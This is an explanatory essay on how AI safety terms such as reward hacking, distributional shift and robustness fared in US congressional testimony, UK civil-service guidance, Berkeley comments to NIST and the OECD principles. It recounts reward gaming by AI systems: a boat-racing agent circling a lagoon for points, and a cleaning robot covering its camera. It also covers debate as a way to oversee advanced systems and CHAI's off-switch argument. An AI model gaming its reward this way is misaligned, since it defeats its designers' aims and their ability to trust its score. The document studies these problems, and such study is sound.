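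Four witnesses testified. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced himself as director of Microsoft's Redmond laboratory and co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new nonprofit. Moore (2016) was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and had run machine learning at Google. Both had taken part in the Pittsburgh safety workshop that June. Steve Chien came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Greg Brockman was a co-founder of OpenAI, which had helped produce *Concrete Problems*.

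In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman cited the paper once, as "a roadmap for safety research", and named none of its five problems. He used it as evidence that universities and companies had started to coordinate on responsible development. He then recommended regular meetings between industry and the government's AI subcommittee, so that companies would know what to monitor in their own work.

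He asked for money in a different part of the statement, using a different argument. He wanted Congress to maintain or increase funding for basic AI research so that breakthroughs would happen in the United States. He quoted an estimate that the best level of spending on basic research is two to four times the actual level. The government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so the estimate would imply spending between $2.2 billion and $4.4 billion. His argument gave senators a reason to raise the budget, but not to spend any of it on reward hacking.

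Some of the ideas behind the five problems do appear in Brockman's statement, but for a different purpose. He wrote that modern systems will act in the world and that "their actions will influence their surroundings". *Concrete Problems* treats this influence as a source of accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase. Brockman instead concluded that fixed data sets are a poor way to measure progress and that the government should hold more contests like the military's 2004 desert race for driverless cars. He also expected future systems to "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble" and presented this as a strength, though improvisation can also cause failures, such as a robot covering its camera.

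The senators asked about long-term dangers in the language newspapers used. The Register (2016) reported that they brought up Elon Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI. Horvitz replied that there was a lot of hype about general AI. Brockman thought general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away" and preferred to work on questions that researchers could answer now.

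Moore called current systems "idiot savants" that are "only able to search the space we prescribe really well". The description is accurate, and it makes a machine takeover sound unlikely. But a system that searches thoroughly is also more likely to find a way to hack its reward.

None of this seems to have been the senators' main concern. The Computing Research Association noted that they were particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. Route Fifty (2016) led its account with Cruz's wish for the country to "remain a global leader" and Brockman's case for public research funding.

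### What OpenAI told the House in 2018

Congress held several more hearings on AI over the next two years. The government printed one from December 2017 as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). At another, in February 2018, the House of Representatives (2018) heard from Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, among others. Brockman testified again on 26 June 2018, before two House subcommittees. The record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), contains his written statement, his speech and his replies to later questions.

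The committee's staff had chosen the difference between narrow and general intelligence as the subject. A narrow system does one kind of task, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle many. In her opening remarks, Barbara Comstock, one of the two chairs, asked whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation". She called the idea farfetched and turned to her constituents' concerns about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, listed the priorities of the 2016 research plan aloud. He called the strategy on the safety and security of AI systems "our safety and security", which sounds more like national defence.

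Brockman then listed three ways AGI could cause harmful change. Machines might pursue "goals that are mis-specified by their operator", malicious people might subvert systems already in use, or the economy might grow for its own sake without improving people's lives. The list resembles the division into accidents, misuse and structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe published the following year, although Brockman's second item is closer to what *Concrete Problems* calls security.

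"Mis-specified" is close to the research term, but "operator" implies that a different person is at fault. In the research, that person is usually the designer, who writes the reward before training begins, whereas an operator gives instructions to a finished machine. A legislator who took the phrase literally might think of better training or licences for operators, but neither would correct a faulty reward.

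His written statement, which at seven printed pages had room for more detail, warned of systems that cause social harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal" and compared this to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The comparison does not explain how a machine could do exactly what its reward specifies and still do harm, because a bank can fail for many reasons, but most members would have remembered the collapse.

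Brockman's statement also describes research on scalable oversight without using the term. He wrote that OpenAI had developed a technique "for allowing humans to monitor the behavior of advanced AI systems", which a footnote identifies as *AI Safety via Debate*. Debate is meant to address the problem that people cannot check everything an advanced system does. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person judges between them, in the hope that the person can follow an argument about a problem too hard to solve alone. Brockman explained neither the problem nor the method, so only readers who already knew the research would recognise it.

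| Occasion | Terms or ideas from the research | Use of *Concrete Problems* | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, Senate, 2016 | "Safety" in general | Cited by title | Research funding, contests, measurement, meetings with industry |
| Written statement, House, 2018 | "Poorly-specified goal"; human monitoring of advanced systems | None | Measurement of progress, international coordination |
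| Speech and spoken answers, House, 2018 | "Mis-specified" goals; adversarial examples | None | Measurement of progress, dialogue with government |
| Later written answers, House, 2018 | "Reward structure"; a full example of reward hacking | Cited by web address alone | Action on education and data sets, in reply to questions |

### What the members asked

Twelve members asked questions aloud, and most asked about jobs, education, ethics, diversity or foreign competition. Randy Weber, the other chair, asked the three witnesses present to answer yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a bad position, and all three said yes.

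Marc Veasey was the only member to ask directly whether the worst predictions about AI deserved concern. Brockman answered that things might go wrong because of malicious people, because of the wrong owners and values, or because "the technology itself just wasn't built in a safe way". He did not say what the flaw in the technology might be, although his opening speech had said that the goal might be mis-specified.

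One technical term did reach the members unchanged. Gary Palmer, whose district has an institute for investigating computer crime, asked how AI might help people commit crimes or solve them. Brockman told him about "adversarial examples" and explained that someone could print a patch, stick it on a stop sign and confuse a self-driving car. The term suited a question about crime because an adversarial example involves an attacker. No member asked a question that would have led naturally to "distributional shift".

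Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, had stayed up "way too late" the night before the hearing reading a report on the malicious use of AI, which OpenAI's Brockman cited in his statement. He urged everyone else to look at it. The report, like Palmer's question, concerned people who do harm deliberately. Foster also complained that Congress lacked its own technical advice, and he wanted it to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had closed in the 1990s.

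### Four replies to one question

The fullest account of reward hacking came after the hearing, in response to written questions from Neal Dunn, who had not asked any aloud. He sent each witness the same four questions. The first three were about "psychopath" AIs, compassion and "perfect consciousness", and the fourth was about whether people would create "an algorithm that will override data input".

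The last question could mean several things, and Brockman answered it with an example from a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI had trained a system to play the game by rewarding it for its score, assuming that it would finish the course quickly. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It got a high score this way, although it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

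Some invented figures show why the lagoon is attractive. Suppose a boat that completes the course hits 30 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 300. If the lagoon has three targets that return every five seconds, a boat that circles there earns

3 × 10 ÷ 5 = 6 points a second,

and passes 300 after 50 seconds. If the game runs for three minutes, the circling boat ends with 1,080 points without ever crossing the finishing line.

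Brockman accurately explained that the designers wanted a high score achieved "in a way consistent with the spirit of the game", but that this spirit is much harder to program than the score. He also corrected Dunn's premise that the system had overridden its data, explaining that it had used the data to find an outcome nobody expected. He then mentioned a paper on the technical problems that researchers must solve to make systems act "in accordance with our actual objectives". The footnote gives only a web address, which leads to *Concrete Problems*. Brockman's replies therefore put a full account of reward hacking into the congressional record, with a real case and a link to the relevant paper, but they contain neither the term "reward hacking" nor the paper's title.

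The other replies depended heavily on who was answering. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon took the question to be about rules that a system should obey whatever it learns. He thought this possible and praised Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a model. His research included neural networks that keep to fixed constraints while they adapt. Such a network would be useful against known dangers, but nobody had written a rule against what the boat in the lagoon did. Tim Persons of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, replied that his office had not studied the matter and that it belonged in an "ethical framework". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who represented the education charity AI4ALL, thought it too early to speculate and recommended humility.

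Dunn's first question concerned Norman, a program that MIT researchers had trained on frightening images and that then described new images in frightening terms. Carbonell dismissed Norman as "a publicity stunt". Brockman used it to distinguish deliberate from inadvertent training. He included risks from a system's "reward structure" among the inadvertent ones, and gave the example of bias in software for hiring or parole decisions. This put bias, which the members cared about, in the same category as the faults described in *Concrete Problems*. It was a promising way to explain accidents to a legislator, but he had not tried it at the hearing.

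### A car's software in a truck

Carbonell missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but the committee printed his written statement. It describes distributional shift better than anything in Brockman's testimony does, again without using the term.

A person who can drive a car can usually drive a small truck after a few awkward moments. Carbonell pointed out that if someone moved a self-driving car's software into a truck, "disaster may ensue". The camera would be higher, so the software would misjudge distances. The truck would also take longer to stop and would turn differently, and the software might fail to follow its lane.

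The geometry is simple on a flat road. A camera at height h sees a point on the road at an angle θ below the horizontal, and the distance to that point is

d = h ÷ tan θ.

Suppose the software learned with a camera 1.4 metres above the road and now has one at 2.1 metres. For an obstacle 30 metres ahead, tan θ is 2.1 ÷ 30 = 0.07. The software still uses the old height, so it calculates a distance of 1.4 ÷ 0.07 = 20 metres. It underestimates all distances along the road and all widths by a third, so a 3.6-metre lane appears to be 2.4 metres wide, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

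Statisticians partly correct for distribution shift by reweighting the training data. That would not be enough here, because a truck must be steered differently from a car on the same bend, even when the view of the road is identical.

Carbonell did not present any of this as a safety problem. His remedy was transfer learning, in which a system works out what to keep and what to change when it moves to a related task, and he called it a "small but important step towards AGI". Amodei and colleagues also wanted something more modest, a system that detects that it is in a truck and slows down or asks for help. A committee that followed Carbonell would have funded research to make systems more general. That might well have reduced the danger, but no one would have had to ask whether a system could detect when it lacked the knowledge it needed.

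### From GAO's experts to GAO's answers

Persons based his testimony on GAO's 2017 forum of experts and the resulting report, which his office published in March 2018. OpenAI had taken part in the study. GAO's staff did not name the speakers in the testimony, but one remark can be traced from the forum to the last page that reflects it.

At the forum, a participant said that people will have to design systems for environments where "we cannot anticipate in advance all the things that could go wrong". *Concrete Problems* makes a very similar argument about side effects and safe exploration. GAO's staff kept the remark in the written testimony but put it under the heading "Exploring computational ethics and explainable AI". Computational ethics means building agreed values into a system's choices, and explainable AI is research on systems that can explain their decisions.

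In its answer to Dunn's questions, Persons's office used the heading but left out the sentence about an unforeseen environment. It told him that participants wanted research on computational ethics and explainable AI, so that systems could "inspect why they did something". An explanation helps after a failure, or when someone is there to read it, but the ability to give one may not stop a robot from putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

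A similar loss occurred in the spoken answers. Paul Tonko asked what universities needed to excel in AI research. Persons recommended real-world test sites and said he had learned from OpenAI that these systems often "come out with surprising results". Officials rarely named the laboratory that gave them an idea, as Persons did here, but he did not say what the surprises were. If OpenAI had told him about the boat race, his answer turned an example of reward hacking into a general reason for testing that applies to almost any technology.

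GAO's testimony also used "safe" in several senses. Persons wanted "safe environments" for trying out new systems. In the written version, a "safe space" is an arrangement for companies to share confidential data, and a "safe haven" is a trial scheme for new financial rules. None of these refers to safe exploration, although a drafter searching the testimony for "safe" would find all three.

### Committees and panels that write their own reports

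A congressional hearing may produce only a transcript, whereas a UK select committee normally collects written evidence, questions witnesses and publishes a report that cites their evidence in footnotes. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on robotics and AI in October 2016. It included a passage on "verification and validation", an engineering term, and recommended a standing commission on AI. A House of Lords committee followed with a report in April 2018 that proposed five principles for a code of conduct. Neither proposal required an explanation of how a reward function goes wrong, so the committees had little reason to repeat a technical term from the evidence unless it was interesting in itself.

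On advisory panels, outside experts write the reports themselves. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, reported on AI in 2017. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Secretary of Defense, proposed ethical principles in 2019 that included reliability and governability. The largest of these panels was the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in March 2021.

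Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Commission. Its 15 members included Horvitz, Moore and Chien, three of the four witnesses from the 2016 Senate hearing, and Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan. Some members therefore already knew the safety research and could have introduced its terms into the Commission's publications without any public comment, though their presence alone does not show that they did.

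The Commission's files also include a summary of the same material by a reader less interested in safety. This unsigned 16-page paper covers 42 responses to the 2018 request for comments on the federal research plan. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained it and other Commission files under freedom of information law. Its author made notes on each response, then grouped some of the respondents by theme, and finally put nine main themes at the top.

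Readers can trace the response from AAAI, the society of AI researchers, through all three. In the 2019 research plan, officials had used a text that was probably this response or its 2016 predecessor, so there are two official versions to compare.

| AAAI's response, 2018 | 2019 research plan | Notes in the Commission's paper | Themes in the Commission's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discipline of AI safety engineering | Borrowing from safety engineering in other fields | "AI Safety Engineering must become a productive field" | None |
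| Loss of control of AI systems | "Potential misbehavior" | None | None |
| Consider limits on the speed and scale of machine decisions | None | "Speed and scale of AI needs to be limited for our own protection" | None |
| Systems that monitor themselves for failures | Self-monitoring, reprinted from 2016 | "Self-monitoring safety capabilities" | None |
| Bias | Not in Strategy 4's new introduction | "Remove bias" | "Eliminating Algorithm Biases" |

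The notes present AAAI's views fairly generously. They keep the name of the discipline, which the 2019 plan dropped, and they strengthen the point about speed. AAAI had only asked the government to consider limits, but the notes call them necessary for "our own protection". Both the notes and the plan omit loss of control.

More was lost at the next stage, when respondents were grouped by concern. The two words "Remove bias" were enough to place AAAI in the group concerned with bias, but the grouping did not reflect its points on safety because there was no group for that subject.

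OpenAI's entry is shorter. The author reduced the response to three points, on safety research, talent and measurement, and listed OpenAI under none of the themes. The first point is "Prioritize investment in AI Safety research". EPIC had clearly addressed loss of control by calling for an obligation to terminate any AI system that people can no longer control. The author recorded this in the notes but listed EPIC under bias and transparency.

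By a generous count, the notes on nine of the 42 responses refer to the safety of AI systems. The paper lists the same number of respondents under bias, so safety wasn't missing for lack of mentions. But the nine meant different things by safety. The American College of Radiology wanted algorithms that were safe for patients, General Electric wanted AI to be as safe as its alternatives, and the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote about "dependability". Two others seem to have repeated the title of the plan's own safety chapter. Someone sorting the notes by subject could easily have put these under medicine, industry and defence without noticing that they had a word in common.

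Commenters used "robustness" just as inconsistently. The Institute for Defense Analyses used it to mean performance that holds up in general. IBM wanted research on the "trade off between model accuracy and robustness", probably meaning resistance to attack, since a model trained to withstand adversarial examples often makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. An adviser who merged the two comments would have found more support for robustness but been less sure what to fund.

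### Who left the terms out?

The author's own sense of what mattered is as good an explanation for these losses as a committee's need for words that support a recommendation. Most of the main themes in the Commission's paper do fit the second explanation, because they are instructions, such as "Remove government impediments to development". "Reward hacking" names a fault, and an official has to work out separately what to do about it. But OpenAI's point about safety research was already a short, plain recommendation beginning with "Prioritize", and it still did not become a theme. The author did not require wide support for a theme either, since two of the six themes used to group respondents had only two respondents each.

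The evidence from Congress better supports the other explanation, that the witnesses simplified first. Brockman left the five problems out of his 2016 statement, so the Senate committee could not have removed them. A five-minute speaking limit does not explain why his seven pages of written testimony lacked a clear example of a misspecified reward. He had the boat race example available and explained it in two paragraphs when Dunn asked.

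Brockman's choices also fit what each audience could do. In June 2018 he called safety research "critically important" in his written statement to the House, but his formal recommendations were for measurement and international coordination. That autumn, OpenAI asked the agency revising the federal research plan to invest in safety research. Legislators can order a study of progress in AI fairly easily, while a research plan is the natural place to ask for research. On this reading, Brockman anticipated what the committee would find useful and left out the rest himself.

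What Brockman discussed also depended on the members' questions. Palmer's question about crime led him to discuss adversarial examples, and Dunn's odd question about overriding data led him to discuss reward hacking. He knew the material both times, and neither member used a technical term. A committee with its own technical staff, which Foster wanted, could have asked OpenAI in advance for an example of a system that achieves a high score in the wrong way. The boat race might then have come up in the hearing room, where twelve members could have asked about it, instead of on page 100 of the printed record.

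## Public-sector guidance and international principles, 2019 to 2023

Witnesses in Congress could leave out technical terms because their listeners did not have to build or buy AI systems. From 2019, governments also wrote for people who did: civil servants in charge of AI projects, companies, and the standards bodies that tell engineers what to measure. An EU expert group popularized the phrase "trustworthy AI" in spring 2019, and "robustness" soon became a standard item on lists of what makes a system trustworthy, but "reward hacking" appeared under other names or not at all.

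### A guide for British civil servants

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In June 2019 its ethics fellow, David Leslie, published *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* under his own name, as a guide to responsible AI for the heads of government projects. The institute worked on it with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. The institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) describes the guide as the UK government's official guidance. Leslie, who worked outside government, thanked civil servants in both offices but took sole responsibility for any unclear passages.

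Leslie defines a safe system as accurate, reliable, secure and robust. He says a reliable system behaves "exactly as its designers intended" and "adheres to the specifications it was programmed to carry out", but the cleaning robot that covers its camera meets its specifications without doing what its designers intended. Engineers separate verification from validation to catch this problem, and a project leader who reads Leslie's two requirements as one could miss it.

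Leslie explains that a model trained on past data becomes less accurate when the population changes. He calls this "concept drift", a phrase that statisticians often reserve for a change in the relationship between the input and the right answer. Suppose a benefits office trains a model to spot fraudulent claims. If more students start to claim, the mix of inputs has changed. If fraudsters learn to fill in the form as honest people do, the same answers no longer indicate the same likelihood of fraud, and reweighting the old data will not help. Leslie advises teams to watch for both kinds of change and plan for them.

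Leslie uses the researchers' own term in a form that teams fill in after a system goes live. He asks whether the team has allowed for "distributional shifts in the underlying population" and retrained the model, which a civil servant can answer with evidence. But Leslie relies on the team to notice the shift, which it can do only when it checks, whereas Amodei and colleagues also wanted the system itself to detect that it was performing badly.

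Under "brittleness", Leslie warns that systems can make serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations because they lack the "common-sense ability" to judge what is relevant. In 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council had summed up the five problems as a lack of common sense. Leslie's bibliography lists the Council's report twice, once under the Council's name and once under Ed Felten's. He could have picked up the phrase there, but it is too common to show that he did.

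Leslie comes closest to describing reward hacking under the heading "misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour", where a system finds a course of action that is best for its objective "but harmful to people". This fits the robot that knocks over the vase. It fits the covered camera poorly, because covering a camera need not hurt anyone and does not get the floor clean. Leslie agrees with Amodei and colleagues that nobody can foresee every danger in an open world. His remedies are simulations that show which constraints to program, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and a way for people to override the machine or shut it down. All four could reduce the harm, but none involves rewriting the reward.

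He also places the problem under "security and robustness", alongside adversarial attacks and data poisoning. He defines a robust system as one that works reliably and accurately "under harsh conditions", which include attackers, mistakes by the people who install the system, and "skewed goal-execution by an automated learner". The last example fits the definition poorly because a badly written reward is part of the system, not a condition it operates under. A department that tested its software only against difficult conditions and attackers would learn nothing about flaws in the reward.

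The guide treats goal misspecification better in its assessment of social impact than in its discussion of safety. Before a team builds anything, Leslie wants it to ask how it defines the outcome the system will optimise for, and whether that variable "or its measurable proxy" is a reasonable translation of the project's aim. Suppose a council wants to find children at risk and trains a model on past referrals to social workers, using referrals as a proxy for danger. If two children are in equal danger but one has neighbours who report more often, the model will learn to rate that child as higher risk. Asking Leslie's question would expose this mistake before training began. Because the question is part of a social impact assessment, the idea probably reached him through the debate about fairness as much as through research on accidents.

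*Concrete Problems* is the first entry in Leslie's reading list on safety, but he doesn't cite it in the safety chapter. The guide therefore belongs near the third grade of evidence, a citation with little use of the terms. Even that may overstate the connection, because Leslie wrote that he couldn't have compiled the bibliography without two colleagues, Jess Morley and Corianna Moffatt, and one of them may have added the paper. The list also includes a DeepMind article whose title includes "specification, robustness, and assurance", so he had another source for the broad word within the safety literature.

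Leslie covered reinforcement learning only briefly and wrote mostly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because supervised learning was more widely used. A department that uses a model to sort benefit claims has no agent collecting rewards, so its staff would have seen a chapter on reward hacking as irrelevant.

### What Berkeley asked NIST for

In May 2019 NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards, asked the public which technical standards AI needed. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded, argued in their response that nearly the whole field of AI was based on a mistake.

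CHAI used the term "standard model" for the approach it considered mistaken, in which a person writes down an objective and the machine achieves it as well as possible. Game-playing programs, reinforcement learning and supervised learning all work this way, and so do large parts of economics and engineering. CHAI objected that people can't state their objectives fully and correctly, and sometimes don't know what they want until they have tried it. Its example was social media software that learns to maximise clicks and seriously harms society in the process.

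As an alternative CHAI proposed the "assistance game", in which the machine's payoff is whatever the person's payoff is, but the machine starts out unsure what that is. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a robot has a plan with an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of costing her 20. If it acts at once, the plan is worth on average

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

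If it first lets her look, and she switches it off in the bad case, the average is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10, both choices would be worth 10, so it would gain nothing from her ability to stop it. CHAI described the standard model as this extreme case, in which a machine knows its owner's wishes perfectly from the start. The calculation assumes that she can tell a good plan from a bad one, and CHAI said it was still working on how to allow for human error.

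This was a criticism of the foundations, and it is hard to turn into a standard. CHAI's concrete requests were for something else:

- Companies should publish an account of the possible negative side effects of each AI system they deploy, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe.
- Outside auditors should study groups of users, over periods from a month to ten years, for effects such as addiction or loss of attention.
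- Researchers should have a procedure for deciding whether a result is too dangerous to publish.

Amodei and colleagues had used "side effects" to mean damage to things left out of the objective, such as the vase. Here, CHAI's researchers used it for almost any bad consequence of a technology, including misuse by other people. They drafted a sample warning for social media apps, with an imaginary helpline called 1-800-APP-STOP. They knew the narrower meaning, since they recommended the *Concrete Problems* agenda in answer to a later question, through OpenAI's blog post about it. So safety researchers had begun to broaden the meaning of their own terms before any official did.

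They also advised NIST to use broad words. In their view, federal endorsement of principles such as "AI safety" and "AI transparency" could be "highly effective", because researchers look for topics that will bring them funding, colleagues and recognition. The endorsement signals which topics will receive grants, and researchers can then work out the details.

NIST published its plan for federal work on AI standards that August. The plan set out nine areas for standards, including metrics, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. CHAI had recommended broad headings like these, but NIST had already asked about "trustworthy aspects" of AI in its request, with robustness as an example, so the resemblance is weak evidence of CHAI's influence. None of the nine areas specifically covers publishing accounts of side effects or questioning the fixed objective.

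### The drafts of the 2023 framework

NIST's next large document, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary advice for any organisation that makes or uses AI. It is easier to trace because NIST circulated drafts and published the comments. The first full draft came out in March 2022, with comments due by the end of April.

Researchers at Berkeley commented at every stage. Those who signed in 2022 included Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student in machine learning. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) reviews the text line by line. Most of the same people reviewed the second draft in the same way that September, in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). The table compares five of their requests with what NIST published.

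| Request | Text NIST published |
|---|---|
| Change "use" to "use (or abuse/misuse)" in a sentence on resilience | "use (or abuse or misuse)", in the same sentence |
| Write "trustworthiness characteristics", not "trustworthy characteristics" | "Trustworthiness characteristics" |
| Soften the division between technical and "socio-technical" characteristics | All characteristics are socio-technical |
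| Restore an earlier statement on the alignment of "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" | Nothing on this in the chapter on trustworthiness |
| Ask what perverse behaviour an objective could encourage | No such question at the place they suggested |

The first row is good evidence of borrowing, because the bracketed phrase is unusual and appears exactly where the Berkeley researchers wanted it, and they had asked for it twice. The second row is weaker evidence, because any careful reader might have sent in that correction. The third is also weaker, because the Responsible AI Institute (RAII) also told NIST that it saw little value in the division.

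NIST wrote in its first draft that people must use their judgement to choose "the specific metrics and the precise threshold values". Barrett and colleagues quoted this in their Berkeley letter and asked NIST to apply it to every characteristic instead of just some, and NIST did. Someone who compared only the letter and the final framework would wrongly credit Berkeley with NIST's wording.

The last two rows concern the ideas closest to safety research. NIST's 2021 concept paper mentioned the need to ensure the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. The first draft omitted this statement, and Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore it. In September they proposed adding a question to the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, about what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" an objective could encourage. They took the question from a 2021 paper on specification by Tim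 Rudner and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and explained that a system can meet its literal goals and still cause harm. The question and explanation describe goal misspecification clearly, in language an official could use unchanged.

The researchers wanted the question under a line that tells teams to consider a system's intended tasks "along with unanticipated purposes". In the published version, NIST added advice to that line about whom to consult, including "human factors and socio-technical domain experts", but did not include the question. A team could follow the advice and consider what else people might do with its product without asking how the product itself might pursue its objective. The researchers had more hope for their background paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), by four of the people who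 signed both letters. It has a note for readers who arrive from the framework's section on identifying impacts, so the researchers evidently expected NIST to refer readers to it.

The framework doesn't mention reward hacking, but two of its passages could apply to it. In the chapter that NIST also publishes separately as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the first requirement is that a system be "valid", meaning that there is evidence it meets the requirements of its intended use. Russell and colleagues had classed the example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt as a validity problem. The second passage is about safety. NIST's first draft recommended the ability to shut down "misbehaving systems", which the final version changed to systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". A robot with its camera covered deviates from its intended function, regardless of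 its score. But readers have to know about reward hacking already to see that either passage applies to it.

### One classifier and eight definitions

NIST also replaced its definition of robustness between the drafts. In the March 2022 version, which RAII reproduced without comment, NIST called robustness "a measure of model sensitivity". A robust model would react as little as possible to uncontrolled factors and would keep working when a component failed. NIST suggested measuring robustness by how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and by how many errors the model makes on new data sets.

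The final framework uses a definition from ISO, the international standards body, which describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST dropped the two suggested measures but defined the term's scope more clearly, treating "generalizability" as another name for robustness and placing adversarial examples and data poisoning under security. This usage is closer to distributional shift than that of the 2019 federal research plan, whose new text used "robust" only for resistance to attackers.

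The best-known international definition of robustness is older and comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes "robustness, security and safety" a single principle, under which AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The explanatory text, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. The OECD's staff add that the three qualities are "interlinked", since a security failure can make a car or a household appliance unsafe.

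Machine learning researchers use the word in at least two more exact ways. In work on attacks, a classifier f is robust at an input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than a limit ε.

In work on distributional shift, researchers name a set of conditions and look at performance in the worst of them.

The classifier that scores 95 per cent on familiar cases and 84.5 per cent in use is a fair test of all these because its fault is ordinary. Its score fell because 30 per cent of the cases it met in use were of a new kind, on which it is right 60 per cent of the time, and not because anyone attacked it.

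| Definition of robustness | Does the classifier satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Leslie: reliable and accurate under harsh conditions | Unclear, because he discusses changing data under accuracy and reliability |
| OECD principle: functions appropriately, with no unreasonable safety risk | It depends on the job |
| OECD explanatory text: withstands adverse conditions | It depends whether an ordinary change is "adverse" |
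| NIST's first draft: low sensitivity, perhaps measured by errors on new data | Probably not, with 40 per cent errors on the new kind |
| ISO, as NIST quotes it: maintains its level of performance | No if the level is 95 per cent, yes if it is a minimum of 80 |
| Research on attacks: no small change alters the answer | Possibly, since the new cases are not small changes to old ones |
| Research on shift: acceptable in the worst of the named conditions | It depends on the conditions and on the minimum |
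| Amodei and colleagues: often performs well and detects when it does not | No, if it is as confident about new cases as about old ones |

Most of the answers depend on what counts as appropriate, which the OECD principle leaves open. An accuracy of 84.5 per cent might be appropriate for a machine that sorts parcels but would be alarming in one that reads cancer scans. This flexibility is sensible because the principle has to cover both, but it also means that two honest inspectors could disagree about the same machine.

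The research definition for shift leaves things open too, but it shows what an inspector would have to fill in. If a share s of the cases is new, the classifier's accuracy is

0.95 − 0.35s.

At s = 0.3 this gives 84.5 per cent, and if every case is new it gives 60 per cent. If an inspector requires 90 per cent, the classifier passes as long as s stays below 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or about 14 per cent. Anyone can check the result if a minimum and a range of conditions are written down.

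ISO's own wording also varies. Future, a site run by an investment firm, quoted an ISO definition that requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which no real classifier could do. A requirement to maintain performance under "a variety of circumstances" is achievable but much weaker, because the developer can choose the circumstances.

NIST staff added that a robust system should also act in ways that minimise harm to people if it is operating in an unexpected setting. Suppose an engineer trains the classifier to recognise 90 per cent of the new cases and pass them, but no familiar cases, to a person. Out of every hundred cases, it hands over 27. It still makes 3.5 errors on the 70 familiar cases and 1.2 on the three new ones it misses, for a total of 4.7 instead of 15.5. It is debatable whether the classifier has "maintained its level of performance", since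 it now leaves over a quarter of the work to a person. But it does much less harm and does what Amodei and colleagues wanted, so NIST's explanation of the term is better than the definition itself.

### Why officials preferred the broad word

The strongest argument for "robustness" is that it applies to almost any system, including programs with hand-written rules, neural networks and drones. NIST's first draft used narrower language in its definition of accuracy, which referred to machine learning models. RAII objected that this would exclude many automated systems that make predictions without such models. The final definitions refer to systems instead. "Reward hacking" would have drawn the same objection, because it makes sense only for a system with a reward or something like it.

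Broad terms also make agreement easier. An OECD government worried about hackers and another worried about faulty products could both sign a principle on robustness without either persuading the other. CHAI's advice to NIST shows that some researchers thought a general term was worth the loss of precision. They expected it to attract money and talent, and more precise terms to follow in laboratories.

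Grammar also made "robust" easier to use in principles than "reward hacking". Principles list good qualities, so "AI systems should be robust" is a natural sentence, but the opposite of reward hacking has no short name that an official would recognise. The word "hacking" also suggests an intruder, which may be one reason officials kept placing faulty objectives next to cyberattacks, although no drafter has left a record of this reasoning.

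The argument against using "robustness" as a broad term is that it doesn't specify a test. An organisation can claim robustness after testing its system against noise, stickers on stop signs or last year's data, and each claim would be true in some sense. This leaves the choice of test to the developer, who has an interest in the result.

Using "robustness" to cover reward hacking, as Leslie did, creates a worse problem. The robot with the covered camera loses 0.5 points whether the room has ten messes or a hundred, and it loses the same amount in a dark or smoky room. Judged by its written reward, it maintains its level of performance under a greater variety of circumstances than any robot that actually cleans could. The broad term loosely covers distributional shift, but a robustness test that relied on the written reward would give the reward-hacking robot the highest score.

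Defenders of broad terms can reply that specialists will write the tests later, and ISO's committees have been doing so. An ISO/IEC draft sets out statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, complementing an earlier part on mathematical proof. The earlier part covers performance under "locally varying conditions", which is much narrower than "a variety of circumstances" and which an engineer can check. But it is closer to the research on attacks than to the classifier's trouble with new kinds of cases. With each test, the committee further narrows the meaning of "robustness" and chooses which problems it covers.

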